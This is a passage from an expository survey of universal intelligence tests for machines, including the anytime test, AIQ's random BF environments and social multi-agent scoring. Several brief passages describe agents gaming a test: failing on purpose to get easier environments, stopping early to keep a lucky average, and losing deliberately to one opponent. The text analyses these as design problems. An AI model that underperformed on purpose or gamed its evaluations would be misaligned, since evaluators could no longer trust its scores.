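If rewards are never negative, an agent can raise its total by acting more often. Averaging the rewards doesn't work with Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 on the total, because every agent's average would shrink towards zero as the test went on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop the limit, let each reward range from −1 to 1, and use the average. They also require environments to be balanced, meaning that a random agent's expected reward is zero.

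In one of their examples, a robot sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells, and it has one button for each cell. The robot earns 1 for pressing the white ball's button, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty cell's. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements, two of which have the white ball in the first cell. A robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5, and one that always presses the second or the third averages −0.25. Random pressing averages 0, and a robot that has worked out the rule gets 1 every time. An ape could take the same test without punishment if the examiner gave it no bananas for −1, one for 0 and two for 1.

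The environments must also be reward-sensitive. Whatever the agent has done so far, it must have at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes environments that always give the same reward, and dead ends where the agent's actions no longer affect its reward. The agent can still make irreversible mistakes, as long as it can do better or worse afterwards. Many board games fail this condition because a player can reach a position where every move loses. The examiner could fix that by scoring a loss after 45 moves higher than a loss after 25.

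Reward sensitivity rules out the heaven-or-hell environment that Leike and Hutter used to reverse rankings, but a slightly milder version meets both conditions. Suppose the agent first chooses between two actions. After one, every later action earns either 0.99 or 1, and after the other, either −1 or −0.99. The agent's actions always affect its reward at least slightly, and a random agent averages zero, but the first action determines almost the whole score. The two conditions keep the examiner from wasting time on useless environments, but a badly chosen reference machine can still distort the ranking.

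### Fast, slow and resting subjects

Legg and Hutter left speed out of their definition. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that an extremely slow search through every possibility could then count as intelligent. In their preferred version of the test, each environment runs for a fixed period of physical time, so a faster subject can explore more and make more use of what it finds.

An agent could exploit this by acting at random until its average happened to be positive and then stopping. To prevent that, the test counts only some of the actions if the agent stops early. If the last action came a quarter of the way through the period, only the first quarter of the actions count. An agent that takes 20 actions in the first 15 seconds of a minute and then rests keeps only its first five rewards. The longer it rests, the fewer rewards count, and its score eventually falls to zero.

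### The anytime procedure

The examiner knows neither how able nor how fast the subject is, so the test has to find out as it goes along:

1. Set the complexity level to 1 and the time per environment to one microsecond.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that the subject has not met before, with a complexity between the current level and one below it. If none is left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
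3. Let the subject act until the time runs out, and record its average reward, R.
4. Multiply the complexity level by 1 + R/2. A reward of 1 raises the level by half, and a reward of −1 cuts it in half.
5. Make the time for the next environment 50% longer.
6. Return to step 2. When the examiner stops the test, the score is the average of all the recorded rewards.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare their test to a collection of video games where players move quickly through the easy games and get more time for the hard ones. Adaptive tests for people work similarly, but they base difficulty on earlier test-takers' results, while this test, like the C-test, calculates it from a formula.

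The rule in step 4 discourages agents from cheating by deliberately failing to get easier environments. If any negative reward lowered the level by as much as a good one raised it, an agent could earn 1 in an easy environment, earn −0.01 in the next, and return to the easy level. It would average about 0.5 without solving anything hard. Under the actual rule, an agent that earns 1 at level 10 moves up to level 15 and must then earn −0.67 to get back to 10, so it averages only 0.17 over the two environments.

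The rule for time works less well. The first 35 environments last less than three seconds in total, so a person can do nothing useful in them and gets 35 zeros. In a test with 50 environments, which takes about 21 minutes, a person who averaged 0.8 in the other 15 would score only 0.24. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect speed to matter less as the test gets longer, but because the periods grow so quickly, the zeros would still make up half the results after seven weeks. The examiner could start with longer periods for people, but scores from tests with different starting periods would not be comparable.

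Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts interactions instead of time. A subject that does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one is probably slow but intelligent. They expect the score on either version to stabilize as the test goes on, but do not prove this. Their reason is that complex environments contain many simple patterns that an able subject can exploit.

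### A world with Good and Evil

The procedure needs a supply of suitable environments. Hernández-Orallo (2010), in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*, proposed a class called Λ (lambda). Each environment is a set of cells, with actions that move the agent between them. Every cell has an action for staying put, and the agent can get from any cell to any other. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that the class doesn't use an ordinary grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction, and programmers could give a machine ready-made routines for measuring distance.

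Two special agents, Good and Evil, move between the cells. Good leaves a positive reward wherever it goes and Evil leaves a negative one. These rewards fade, for example by half at each step. The subject collects the reward in its cell, and that reward then drops to zero. Good and Evil follow the same program and differ only in the sign of their rewards, so the environments are balanced, meaning that a subject that moves at random gains as much from one as it loses to the other. In the full version, other agents and objects can also move around, react to one another and behave in any way that a computer can calculate.

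### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified test of this kind to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Like the one-step learner described earlier, Q-learning keeps a table, but each entry estimates later rewards as well as the next one. The people, aged 20 to 50, were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department.

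Each test had seven environments, with 3 to 9 cells. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80. Together the seven took 350 steps, which the researchers expected to take a person about 20 minutes. The test didn't adapt to the subject or take speed into account. Whatever happened, Good and Evil repeated a fixed list of moves, such as 201210200, in which each digit stands for an action. On average, the list had as many moves as the environment had cells, so a subject could see it repeat several times.

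The people saw coloured squares on a screen, with neutral symbols for Good and Evil, and had to work out which symbol was which. An upward arrow in a green circle meant a positive reward, and a downward arrow in a red circle meant a negative one. Q-learning received the same information as data. Each person and Q-learning faced the same seven environments, for a total of 140 exercises per side.

| | Q-learning | People |
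|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.444 | −0.257 |
| Environment sizes (out of 7) where that correlation was significant | 7 | 2 |

The difference between the means was not statistically significant (P = .506). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The number of cells had no significant effect either. With only 20 people, the experiment can't show that humans and Q-learning performed equally well. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the plausible range for the true difference between a human lead of 0.05 and a Q-learning lead of 0.09, which makes a large human advantage on this test unlikely.

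The researchers estimated the complexity of each exercise by compressing the list of moves with an ordinary file-compression program. Q-learning and people both earned less as complexity rose, and the estimate accounted for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and 7% in people's. The estimate is crude because such programs compress very short strings poorly. One list of 26 digits shrank only to a length of 19, so the estimate probably reflects mostly how long the list was.

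### Why people did not win

The researchers had tuned Q-learning for this kind of environment. They tried 400 combinations of its two settings, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, and kept the best. The people had no comparable preparation. The tuning probably raised the program's score, but it can't explain why people scored so low.

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) gives some idea of what higher scores would require. It compared Q-learning with three simple agents over 10,000 steps. In one environment with eight cells, an agent that moved towards Good when it was in a neighbouring cell, and otherwise moved at random to avoid Evil, averaged nearly 0.5. Q-learning slowly climbed to about 0.625, and an agent that could foresee Good's next move reached about 0.83. The first agent's simple rule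 averaged about twice the people's score, but the comparison is loose because that agent knew from the start which agent was Good and the sessions were much longer.

Expectations from earlier exercises may also have held people back when they didn't fit the next pattern. A researcher can avoid this problem with Q-learning by wiping its memory between exercises. These expectations could also help explain why people's rewards were less closely related to complexity. But the exercises had so little in common that people couldn't build on what they had learned, which they are supposed to do better than a simple algorithm.

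It isn't clear that a longer test would have helped. People found some of the patterns in the most complex exercises very difficult, and Q-learning needs many interactions to learn well, so extra time might have increased its lead.

The environments are the most convincing explanation. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness suspect that people did no better than Q-learning because the environments had a simple random pattern structure, which suits algorithms better than people. A random list of moves had no deeper meaning to discover, and there were so few situations that a table could store them all. Nothing in the environment reacted, so the subject gained nothing from working out what another agent was trying to do. The environments also had no noise, so Q-learning never had to separate patterns from chance events.

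Legg and Veness also object that the design differs greatly from Υ. The researchers generated small networks of randomly connected cells instead of the programs for a universal machine that Υ would require, and they measured complexity with a compression program. The result is therefore weak evidence about Υ, though it shows how much can go wrong in a practical approximation.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also think their own test was not general enough, because they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. They say the experiment cannot prove that the test lacked generality. They think the main problem was how they chose environments. The universal distribution favours very simple patterns, and it makes rich interaction extremely unlikely even in complex environments. They would give more weight to environments that react to the subject, require social abilities and let the subject build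 up knowledge. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) examined which environments to use instead.

This conclusion assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Few would disagree, but a universal test was supposed to rank agents without such assumptions. Legg and Hutter had suggested that people might not score especially high on Υ compared with some learning algorithms, so someone who fully accepted their definition could accept a tie. For everyone else, the tie shows that a test can treat people and machines alike and still fail to put them on a meaningful common scale.

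### Later results from the project

The comparison with simple agents also raised the question of whether an environment's complexity measures its difficulty. Averaged over many environments, Q-learning's reward fell as complexity rose, while the rewards of the follower and the agent with foresight hardly changed. The one-sentence rule worked about as well against a complicated list of moves as against a simple one. Hernández-Orallo later proposed defining a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that performs acceptably. By that measure, many of these environments were about equally easy, whatever their complexity.

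*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) tested several learning algorithms in environments where they had to cooperate or compete with other agents. *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) focused on measuring abilities rather than performance on particular tasks.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) argue in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that the results show only that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", not that it fails to be universal. By a universal test they mean a single task with a different interface for each kind of subject. The prototype met this standard, since people saw pictures and Q-learning received data about the same environments. An interface must not add or hide information, but it can still greatly affect performance.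 People would do much worse if they saw the cells as a raw string of characters, even though the string contains everything in the picture.

A subject's score should be the best it can achieve through any fair interface. The anytime test adjusts how long the subject has to act but not how long it can look at the information, so it tries only some of the possible interfaces. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to locate even one in that time. An examiner can never be sure of having found the best of so many possible interfaces, so scores will tend to be too low. But a long search may also train the subject, so that its score partly reflects what it learned from the examiner.

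An interactive test is harder to give if the examiner doesn't know what the subject finds rewarding, or hasn't noticed that there is a subject to test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a practical test for every possible agent in the physical world is "just a theoretical idea". They are more hopeful about restricted settings, such as a virtual world where the examiner knows how the agents communicate and what rewards them.

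## What happens when the test environments are random programs?

Legg and Veness wanted to test only artificial agents, so they didn't need an interface that people could use, and their test could stay much closer to Υ. In this test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), each environment is a randomly generated program, and an agent's score is its average reward. Several well-known learning algorithms ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. A later reproduction largely confirmed this order, but in about half of the random programs, the reward is pure chance or depends on the agent's action in a trivial way.

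### Sampling in place of weights

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* turns the infinite sum into a short procedure:

1. Generate symbols at random until they make a complete program.
2. Run the program as an environment. If it takes too long to respond in any cycle, discard it and generate another.
3. Let the agent act for a fixed number of steps and record its average reward.
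4. Repeat with thousands of new programs and average the results.

The procedure needs no explicit weights because it repeats the earlier lottery over environments many times. If a tester generates 3,200 programs by flipping coins, about 800 will begin with the 2-bit program from that example, 400 with the 3-bit program and 100 with the 5-bit program. Simple environments therefore come up more often, in the proportions the formula requires.

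Sampling also avoids the search for shortest programs. According to Legg and Veness, the C-test's designers had to run over 2 trillion programs to calculate the complexity of a 15-symbol program. Many of the programs AIQ uses are longer, so such a search would be hopeless. But the tester never learns how complex an environment is, only the length of one program that produces it.

AIQ therefore estimates something slightly different from Υ. In Υ, an environment's weight depends only on its shortest program, but AIQ samples programs at random and can draw any program for that environment. If an environment has one 10-bit program and three 12-bit programs, its weight in Υ is 4/4,096, while the chance of drawing it is 7/4,096. This difference is fairly harmless, since the shortest program still has the most influence and Solomonoff's original theory also counted every program.

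The test departs further from Υ in how it treats time. Υ covers only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, but a tester can't tell whether a random program will stay within that limit. Geometric discounting would keep the total finite, but it gives the least weight to the last steps, when the agent has learned the most. Legg and Veness instead give every episode the same number of steps and count all rewards equally. The tester's choice of episode length therefore determines how much slow learning lowers an agent's score, and this choice later affected the ranking.

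### A language with eight instructions

The reference machine runs a version of BF, a tiny programming language that works on a tape of cells, each containing a small whole number. Two instructions move left or right along the tape, two add or subtract 1 in the current cell, one reads a number from the input and one writes a number to the output. The last two are brackets, and the code between them repeats until the current cell contains zero. Legg and Veness chose BF because random programs are easy to generate in it. They added an instruction that puts a random number in the current cell, so that environments could involve chance.

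In each cycle, the program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions. The first number it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation. *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test* (Vadinský, 2018) gives `,+.#` as an example of a very simple environment. The comma reads the agent's action, the plus sign adds 1, the full stop writes the result as the reward, and the hash sign ends the program. In the standard setting, actions and cells take the values 0 to 4, and adding 1 to 4 gives 0. If these five values are evenly spaced on the reward scale, an agent earns +100 every time it chooses action 3 and −100 every time it chooses action 4.

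A program may take up to 1,000 computation steps per cycle, and it stops early if it tries to write too many numbers. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. Legg and Veness discard the rest, along with any program that has no read instruction or no write instruction. They also delete obviously useless code, such as a plus sign followed by a minus sign.

One random bit determines whether the program's rewards have their signs reversed. A randomly acting agent ignores rewards, so on average it loses as much in one version of a program as it gains in the other, and its AIQ is zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had suggested zero as a natural baseline for such an agent, but they required it in every environment, whereas in AIQ it holds only on average.

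### More precise scores from fewer programs

Halving the error in an average normally takes four times as many samples, and a single episode can require a lot of computation. Running the test on several processor cores can easily make it ten times faster. Legg and Veness also used three statistical techniques to get more information from each run.

The first, stratified sampling, divides the programs into groups by length and by the symbols they contain, and runs more tests on the groups where results vary most. Suppose simple programs make up 80% of the total probability and an agent's scores on them have a standard deviation of 10, while the other 20% have a standard deviation of 80. The best split of runs is proportional to each group's probability times its standard deviation. That is 0.8 × 10 to 0.2 × 80, or 8 to 16, so the rarer group should get two-thirds of the runs. The tester then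 weights the two groups' averages by 80% and 20%, which keeps the final score unbiased. With the groups that Legg and Veness chose, this made the test about four times as efficient.

To compare two agents, Legg and Veness run both on the same programs, a technique called common random numbers. This keeps one agent from winning only because its sample was easier. If the agents' rewards vary equally from program to program and have a correlation of 0.9, using the same programs removes 90% of the variance in the difference between their scores. The benefit is greatest when a designer compares a new version of an agent with the old one, because the two tend to succeed and fail on the same programs.

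The third technique, antithetic pairs, runs each program twice, once with its normal rewards and once with their signs reversed. This works extremely well for the random agent, whose gains and losses nearly cancel. An agent that learns can do well in both versions, so its results don't cancel the same way, and the improvement was usually less than 1.5-fold.

### How six agents scored

Legg and Veness tested six agents, listed here from the lowest to the highest score in episodes of 100,000 steps:

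| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring all observations |
| Q(0) | Uses basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Uses Q-learning, but also gives earlier actions some credit for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as an approximation of AIXI |

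Each result came from 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which was too slow to test on that many. Legg and Veness tried various settings for each agent and reported the best.

This procedure makes part of the order unsurprising. Q(0) is Q(λ) with λ set to zero, so the best version of Q(λ) could hardly score lower than Q(0) in any environments. The positions of Freq and MC-AIXI are more informative, because neither is a special case of its neighbour in the table.

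All the learning agents scored lower in shorter episodes, which left them less time to learn. Their order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which fell behind. Legg and Veness think its complex model of the world is slow to learn but is the most powerful in the end. They tried and failed to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short episodes. AIQ rankings therefore depend on episode length, and the theory doesn't specify which length is right.

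Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's power directly. Running more simulations per decision consistently raised its score in episodes of 50,000 steps. Increasing its context depth, which lets it learn a larger model, seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8. The measurements were too imprecise to be sure, and Legg and Veness suggested that greater depth might help only in longer episodes.

Legg and Veness also checked whether very short programs dominated the test, as the simplicity weighting might suggest. BF has ten symbols here, including the random instruction and the end marker. If all ten are equally likely, adding a symbol makes a program one-tenth as likely, but there are nine times as many programs of the new length. Each length's total probability is therefore only 10% lower than that of the previous length. In a sample of 200,000 valid programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer,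 but a substantial share had 20 or more. In tests of HLQ(λ), the stratified sampler cut the share of short programs to 20%. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but they found many 30-symbol programs incomprehensible.

### Does the order survive a repeat?

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), Vadinský repeated the experiment with newly generated programs. In the standard setting, the agents' best scores were in the same order as in the original. At 100,000 steps, Freq and the three versions of Q-learning each scored about one point lower than before. MC-AIXI scored 4.3 points lower at 100,000 steps and 3.5 points higher at 1,000. Vadinský attributes these larger differences to MC-AIXI's settings, because he didn't know which ones Legg and Veness had used.

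Legg and Veness had tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5 and reported qualitatively the same results, with slower learning when there were more symbols. But when Vadinský changed the number of symbols, and with it the number of actions, the order of the agents changed. Scores fell as the number of actions grew for every agent except Freq, and MC-AIXI's fell the most. He used the same settings throughout, so the agents may have been too finely tuned for five symbols. Changing how much the agents could observe had little effect, except on MC-AIXI.

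MC-AIXI's score depended heavily on its settings. Vadinský tested 840 combinations in episodes of 100,000 steps. The agent averaged about 40 when it planned only one step ahead and about 49 when it planned further. The best group of settings averaged 52 and the worst 27, a wider range than the differences he found among the agents. An AIQ score therefore describes an agent with particular settings, and a fair comparison requires a search for the best settings, which takes a lot of computation. The best group used a context depth of 8, while otherwise similar settings with depths of 16 and 32 averaged 50. Doubling the episode length had not made greater depth useful.

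In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, the published account of the reproduction, Vadinský (2018) considers AIQ reliable but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. Legg and Veness are also cautious in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, calling their result a single data point in favour of simple, natural machines, although they are somewhat reassured that BF was the first machine they tried. They also reversed the order of reward and observation on the tape and raised the computation limit, with no important effect.

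These variations are all small changes to one language, so it would help to repeat the test with a very different one. Legg and Veness suggest adapting the C-test's register machine by adding instructions to read actions and write rewards. It would also help to test agents that nobody has already ranked, since reproducing an expected order can show only that a test isn't badly broken, not that it would settle a real disagreement.

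### What the random programs contain

A 30-symbol program may be hard to understand because it does something complicated or because it contains a lot of useless code. To find out which, Vadinský searched 200,000 of AIQ's programs for patterns of symbols that indicate how the programs behave. The share of programs in each category is an estimate, because very different code can produce the same behaviour. A program can also belong to more than one category.

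| Type of program | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The reward is always random | 17% |
| The reward always depends trivially on the action, as in `,+.#` | 34% |
| A particular action can trigger a further process | At most 50% |
| Some code has no effect because a later instruction overwrites its result | 74% |

Programs with random rewards don't help compare agents, because every agent averages zero in them. If they make up 17% of the total, even a perfect agent cannot score more than about 83. Where the reward depends trivially on the action, an agent as simple as Freq can find the best action. Only the programs in the third row have much chance of testing complex behaviour, and not all of them do.

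The amount of useless code also weakens the evidence from program lengths. In `+,.#`, for example, the plus sign has no effect because the comma replaces the number in the cell. The program is one symbol longer than `,.#` but produces the same environment. Many of the longer programs must be simpler than they look, so programs that are effectively short may dominate the test more than a count by length would show.

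Vadinský changed the program generator to produce fewer of these problematic programs. Leaving out programs with random rewards is easy to justify, since it spreads the scores out without changing the expected order. Leaving out trivial programs is more questionable, because agents can differ in how quickly they learn even an easy task, and Υ is designed to give such tasks a large weight.

Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, used AIQ to compare Q-learning with two methods that train neural networks, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training but differed greatly with little training. Q-learning started ahead, and PPO learned faster than VPG.

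Vadinský and Zeman think these findings suggest that AIQ is useful, because they match earlier research on how quickly the methods learn. But neural networks are meant for environments far too large for a table. Since a table eventually does as well as a network on this test, the test probably contains few such environments. Vadinský had already suspected that the test was not complex enough when he found only small differences among the original agents. Still, in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged AIQ the most suitable candidate for a practical test at the time. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) have since applied it to a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*.

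### Sampling games instead

If most random programs make poor tests, one can instead sample from a language that describes only games. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber proposed this in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), the same year as AIQ, but did not carry it out. They point out that if one arbitrarily assigns parts of a universal machine's memory to actions, observations and rewards, hardly any of its programs will be games in a meaningful sense. Games also have a natural reward, the score, and designers usually make them so that beginners can progress while experts still have something to learn.

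It is hard to find a language that describes many kinds of games briefly. A language developed at Stanford can in principle describe very many games, but its example description of tic-tac-toe takes two pages, so random text would practically never produce it. Ludi, a language for a narrower family of board games, describes tic-tac-toe in only six lines. Schaul and colleagues suggest that a language could even include a complete 3D game engine, so that short descriptions would produce rich worlds. That would make the test more relevant to people, but it would also build a lot of human design into the measure of simplicity.

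Their scoring rule differs from AIQ's in a way that would help slow learners. The agent has a total time budget for each game and decides when to stop practising. Its score is the average over the games it plays after that. Exploring early on therefore doesn't lower its score, whereas in AIQ every early mistake lowers the average. Letting the agent choose also avoids a problem with measuring improvement directly, which would reward an agent for deliberately playing badly at the start.

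Schaul and colleagues expect critics to object that most random games will be meaningless. They reply that these games would not bias the ranking much, because every agent fails at impossible games and every agent with minimal intelligence masters trivial ones, so the interesting games decide the order. Impossible games indeed don't change the order, but they make the test less efficient. If two agents differ by 20 points in one game out of ten and tie in the rest, their averages differ by only 2 points, and the tester needs many more games to detect the difference. The large differences between Q-learning, VPG and PPO after little training suggest that trivial games can affect the ranking, at least under AIQ's scoring. Schaul and colleagues also propose checking automatically that each game is playable and learnable before using it, much as Vadinský later filtered AIQ's programs.

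Recent work still uses games to measure general intelligence. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) uses newly generated games, and *AI GameStore* (2026) uses games that people made for one another. The human games are probably better than random BF programs at revealing abilities that people care about. But an agent's average score on them does not estimate Υ, because they were not sampled with probabilities determined by their simplicity.

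Nobody appears to have published AIQ scores for the leading language models. The closest work, by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, tests models on short binary strings and gives them no environment to act in. AIQ would be an interesting addition because a language model is unlikely to have seen a particular long random BF program in its training data. The number of actions is a serious obstacle, since 10,000 programs with 100,000 steps each require a billion. At one second per action, a single copy of a model would need about 32 years. Ten thousand copies working in parallel could finish in 28 hours, but they would still have to choose a billion actions between them. The model could avoid choosing most of these if it could work out each environment's rule early and write a short program to play the remaining steps.

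## How should a measure of intelligence treat other agents?

Υ covers every computable environment but gives very little weight to those that contain other agents. Suppose a game takes 100 bits to describe and a competent opponent takes another 1,000. Adding the opponent divides the game's weight by 2^1,000, so skill at dealing with others hardly affects the score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues objected in 2011 that such weights might suit a definition of intelligence for Mars. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children did similarly well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks. If that is right, Υ gives little weight to much of what distinguishes people from other apes.

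A short program with simple laws might produce a world where life eventually evolves, but it would need extra bits to place the tested agent near that life and make the agent's rewards depend on it. Some unusual reference machine would give social environments a large weight, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that finding that machine would amount to solving the original problem.

### Environments filled with survivors

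Their solution is the Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. It starts with an environment μ that has room for m agents. The environment and the agents all get simplicity weights:

p₀(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = 2^(−K(μ)) × 2^(−K(π₁)) × … × 2^(−K(πₘ))

At this stage nearly all the agents are very simple. A process of selection then changes their probabilities:

1. Let every agent act for one step, and update its average reward R, which lies between −1 and 1.
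2. Remove each agent with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small constants, and put a new agent in its place.
3. With a small probability c, replace the environment but keep the agents.
4. Repeat.

After i steps, an agent π has a new probability, qᵢ(π). The Darwin–Wallace distribution of degree i uses these probabilities for the agents and keeps the simplicity weight for the environment.

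With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always earns 1 has a 1% chance of removal at each step, and one that always earns −1 has an 11% chance. There are no genes, mutations or offspring, and every agent has the same possible actions, so only behaviour matters. Replacing the environment prevents agents from succeeding by specialising in one environment.

The definition allows new agents to come from either the starting distribution or the current one, and the choice matters a great deal. If they always come from the starting distribution, an agent's long-run share is proportional to its starting weight times its average lifetime. Lifetimes in this example range from about 9 to 100 steps, so success can raise one agent's share relative to another's by a factor of 11 at most. That isn't enough to make up for four extra bits of program length, which reduce an agent's starting weight by a factor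 of 16.

If the new agents come from the current distribution, the share of an agent that always earns 1 compounds at about 10% per step while nearly all the other agents earn −1. Such an agent could overcome a handicap of 1,000 bits in roughly 7,300 steps. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose this kind of replacement when they restated the definition in 2012, and it is the better choice if the aim is to fill environments with sophisticated agents.

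The distribution also addresses a circularity in testing agents against each other. A win at chess is weak evidence of a player's skill unless the opponent's skill is known, and measuring that requires another test. The distribution weights the first agents by simplicity, so nobody has to judge their intelligence, and each later population faces the survivors of the previous one.

Nobody can calculate the distribution exactly, because it depends on K, and even a computable version would take far too long. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore propose approximating it with existing AI programs. Testers would run the programs, keep those with the best results, and put them in the next, harder test. A very able agent might do badly in an early round, so testers would sometimes reintroduce rejected agents. The procedure needs neither human judges nor language, and it could continue past human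 ability. But a good result shows only that an agent did well among the programs that someone happened to include.

### Turing tests for programs

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, applies the same idea to Turing's imitation game, with programs in place of the people. The simplest version is the game of matching pennies, in which two players show heads or tails at the same time. The predictor gains a point and the evader loses one if the coins match, and the reverse happens if they differ.

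Two of their example programs show how much a program's score depends on its opponent. When playing as predictors, both open with tails. After that, one program, which we can call Copier, always repeats the opponent's first move, and the other, Contrarian, always plays the opposite of that move. The table gives their average scores over ten rounds against two simple evaders.

| Evader | Copier's moves | Copier's score | Contrarian's moves | Contrarian's score |
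|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Tails, then heads | 0.8 | Always tails | −1 |
| Heads once, then tails | Tails, then heads | −1 | Always tails | 0.8 |

The ranking reverses when the opponent changes. If both evaders have equal weight, the predictors tie at −0.1. If the program for "always heads" is one bit shorter, it gets twice the weight under a simplicity weighting, and Copier scores 0.2 while the other predictor scores −0.4.

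A more adaptable predictor is less sensitive to this choice. One that opens with tails and then repeats the opponent's latest move scores 0.8 against the first evader and 0.6 against the second. It ranks above both Copier and Contrarian unless the second evader has at least 90% of the weight.

Playing the programs against one another doesn't determine their ranking either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add a program that always plays heads as predictor and tails as evader, and they have both programs in each pair play both roles. The added program loses to Copier and beats Contrarian, yet Copier and Contrarian tie.

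Hibbard proposed ranking a predictor by the highest class of evaders in which it can beat every member. This avoids choosing weights, but a single loss can greatly lower an agent's rank. For example, a predictor that deliberately loses whenever it recognises a certain very simple evader would rank in the lowest class, even if it beats almost every other evader. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore prefer to average results, which again requires choosing weights.

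They propose to update the weights after each round of games. An agent's new weight is proportional to r times its old weight plus (1 − r) times its average score, so a larger r makes the weights change more slowly. Suppose three agents have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and r is one half. Their new weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, so the agent with the highest score has the most influence on the next round. This method looks intractable for a huge population of programs, so they suggest a rating system like the Elo ratings in chess as a more practical alternative.

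The version closest to Turing's has three programs. An interrogator sends out strings, a reference program tries to predict them, and the program under test, the imitator, tries to give the same answers as the reference. The interrogator earns reward when the reference predicts well and when the imitator fails to match it. Both rewards are necessary, because an interrogator rewarded only for the reference's success would ask trivial questions, and one rewarded only for the imitator's failure could send random strings that the reference couldn't predict either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't know what balance would be best.

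Rewarding the reference for good predictions also addresses a weakness of imitation as a measure. Some unintelligent programs are harder to imitate than intelligent ones, and an imitator of a poor player has to copy its mistakes. Even so, these games test a narrow skill. In matching pennies, a player with a source of truly random bits wins half its rounds in the long run against any opponent, so the game can't measure the intelligence of such players.

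### Scoring an agent that has partners

In most social settings an agent has partners as well as opponents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, extend Υ to cover both. An environment has numbered places for agents, called slots, and a line-up is the list of agents that fill the other slots. The score is an average over all three choices:

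Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) Σ w(i, μ) Σ w(l) R(π, i, μ, l)

The sums run over environments μ, slots i and line-ups l, each with its own weight w. R is the average reward that agent π earns in slot i of environment μ alongside line-up l. The formula measures an agent's success among other agents, so a generous and outgoing agent that earns little reward gets a low score.

Agents are on the same team if they always receive identical rewards. An idle agent with highly capable teammates will therefore do well in that line-up. But the test places other candidates in the same slot with the same teammates, so the idle agent gains no advantage over them.

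To make teams compete, a designer can require the rewards of all agents to add up to zero. If two teammates earn 1/4 each, their three opponents lose 1/6 each. A purely cooperative test can't have this rule, because everyone should be able to gain at once. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use fixed teams because alliances would rarely form by themselves among agents with little social intelligence. With fixed teams, the test can't measure whether an agent knows whom to trust, except where alliances arise between teams.

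The formula says nothing about which weights, environments or companions to choose, and many choices would produce no social behaviour. Suppose two agents solve separate mazes and each receives the average of their two rewards. Their rewards are perfectly correlated, yet neither can help, hinder or even see the other. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore define several properties that a tester can calculate for a given environment and set of agents:

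| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Action dependency | How much an agent's actions change when its companions change |
| Reward dependency | How much its average reward changes |
| Slot reward dependency | How rewards in two slots correlate, from −1 for pure competition to 1 for teammates |
| Anticipation | How much more agents earn with suitable non-random companions than with random ones |
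| Discrimination | How much the results of different agents differ |
| Grading | How often the results of three agents, playing in pairs, give a consistent order |

The maze example has high reward dependency but no real interaction, so a tester needs to check both actions and rewards. Copier, Contrarian and the program that always plays heads fail the grading test.

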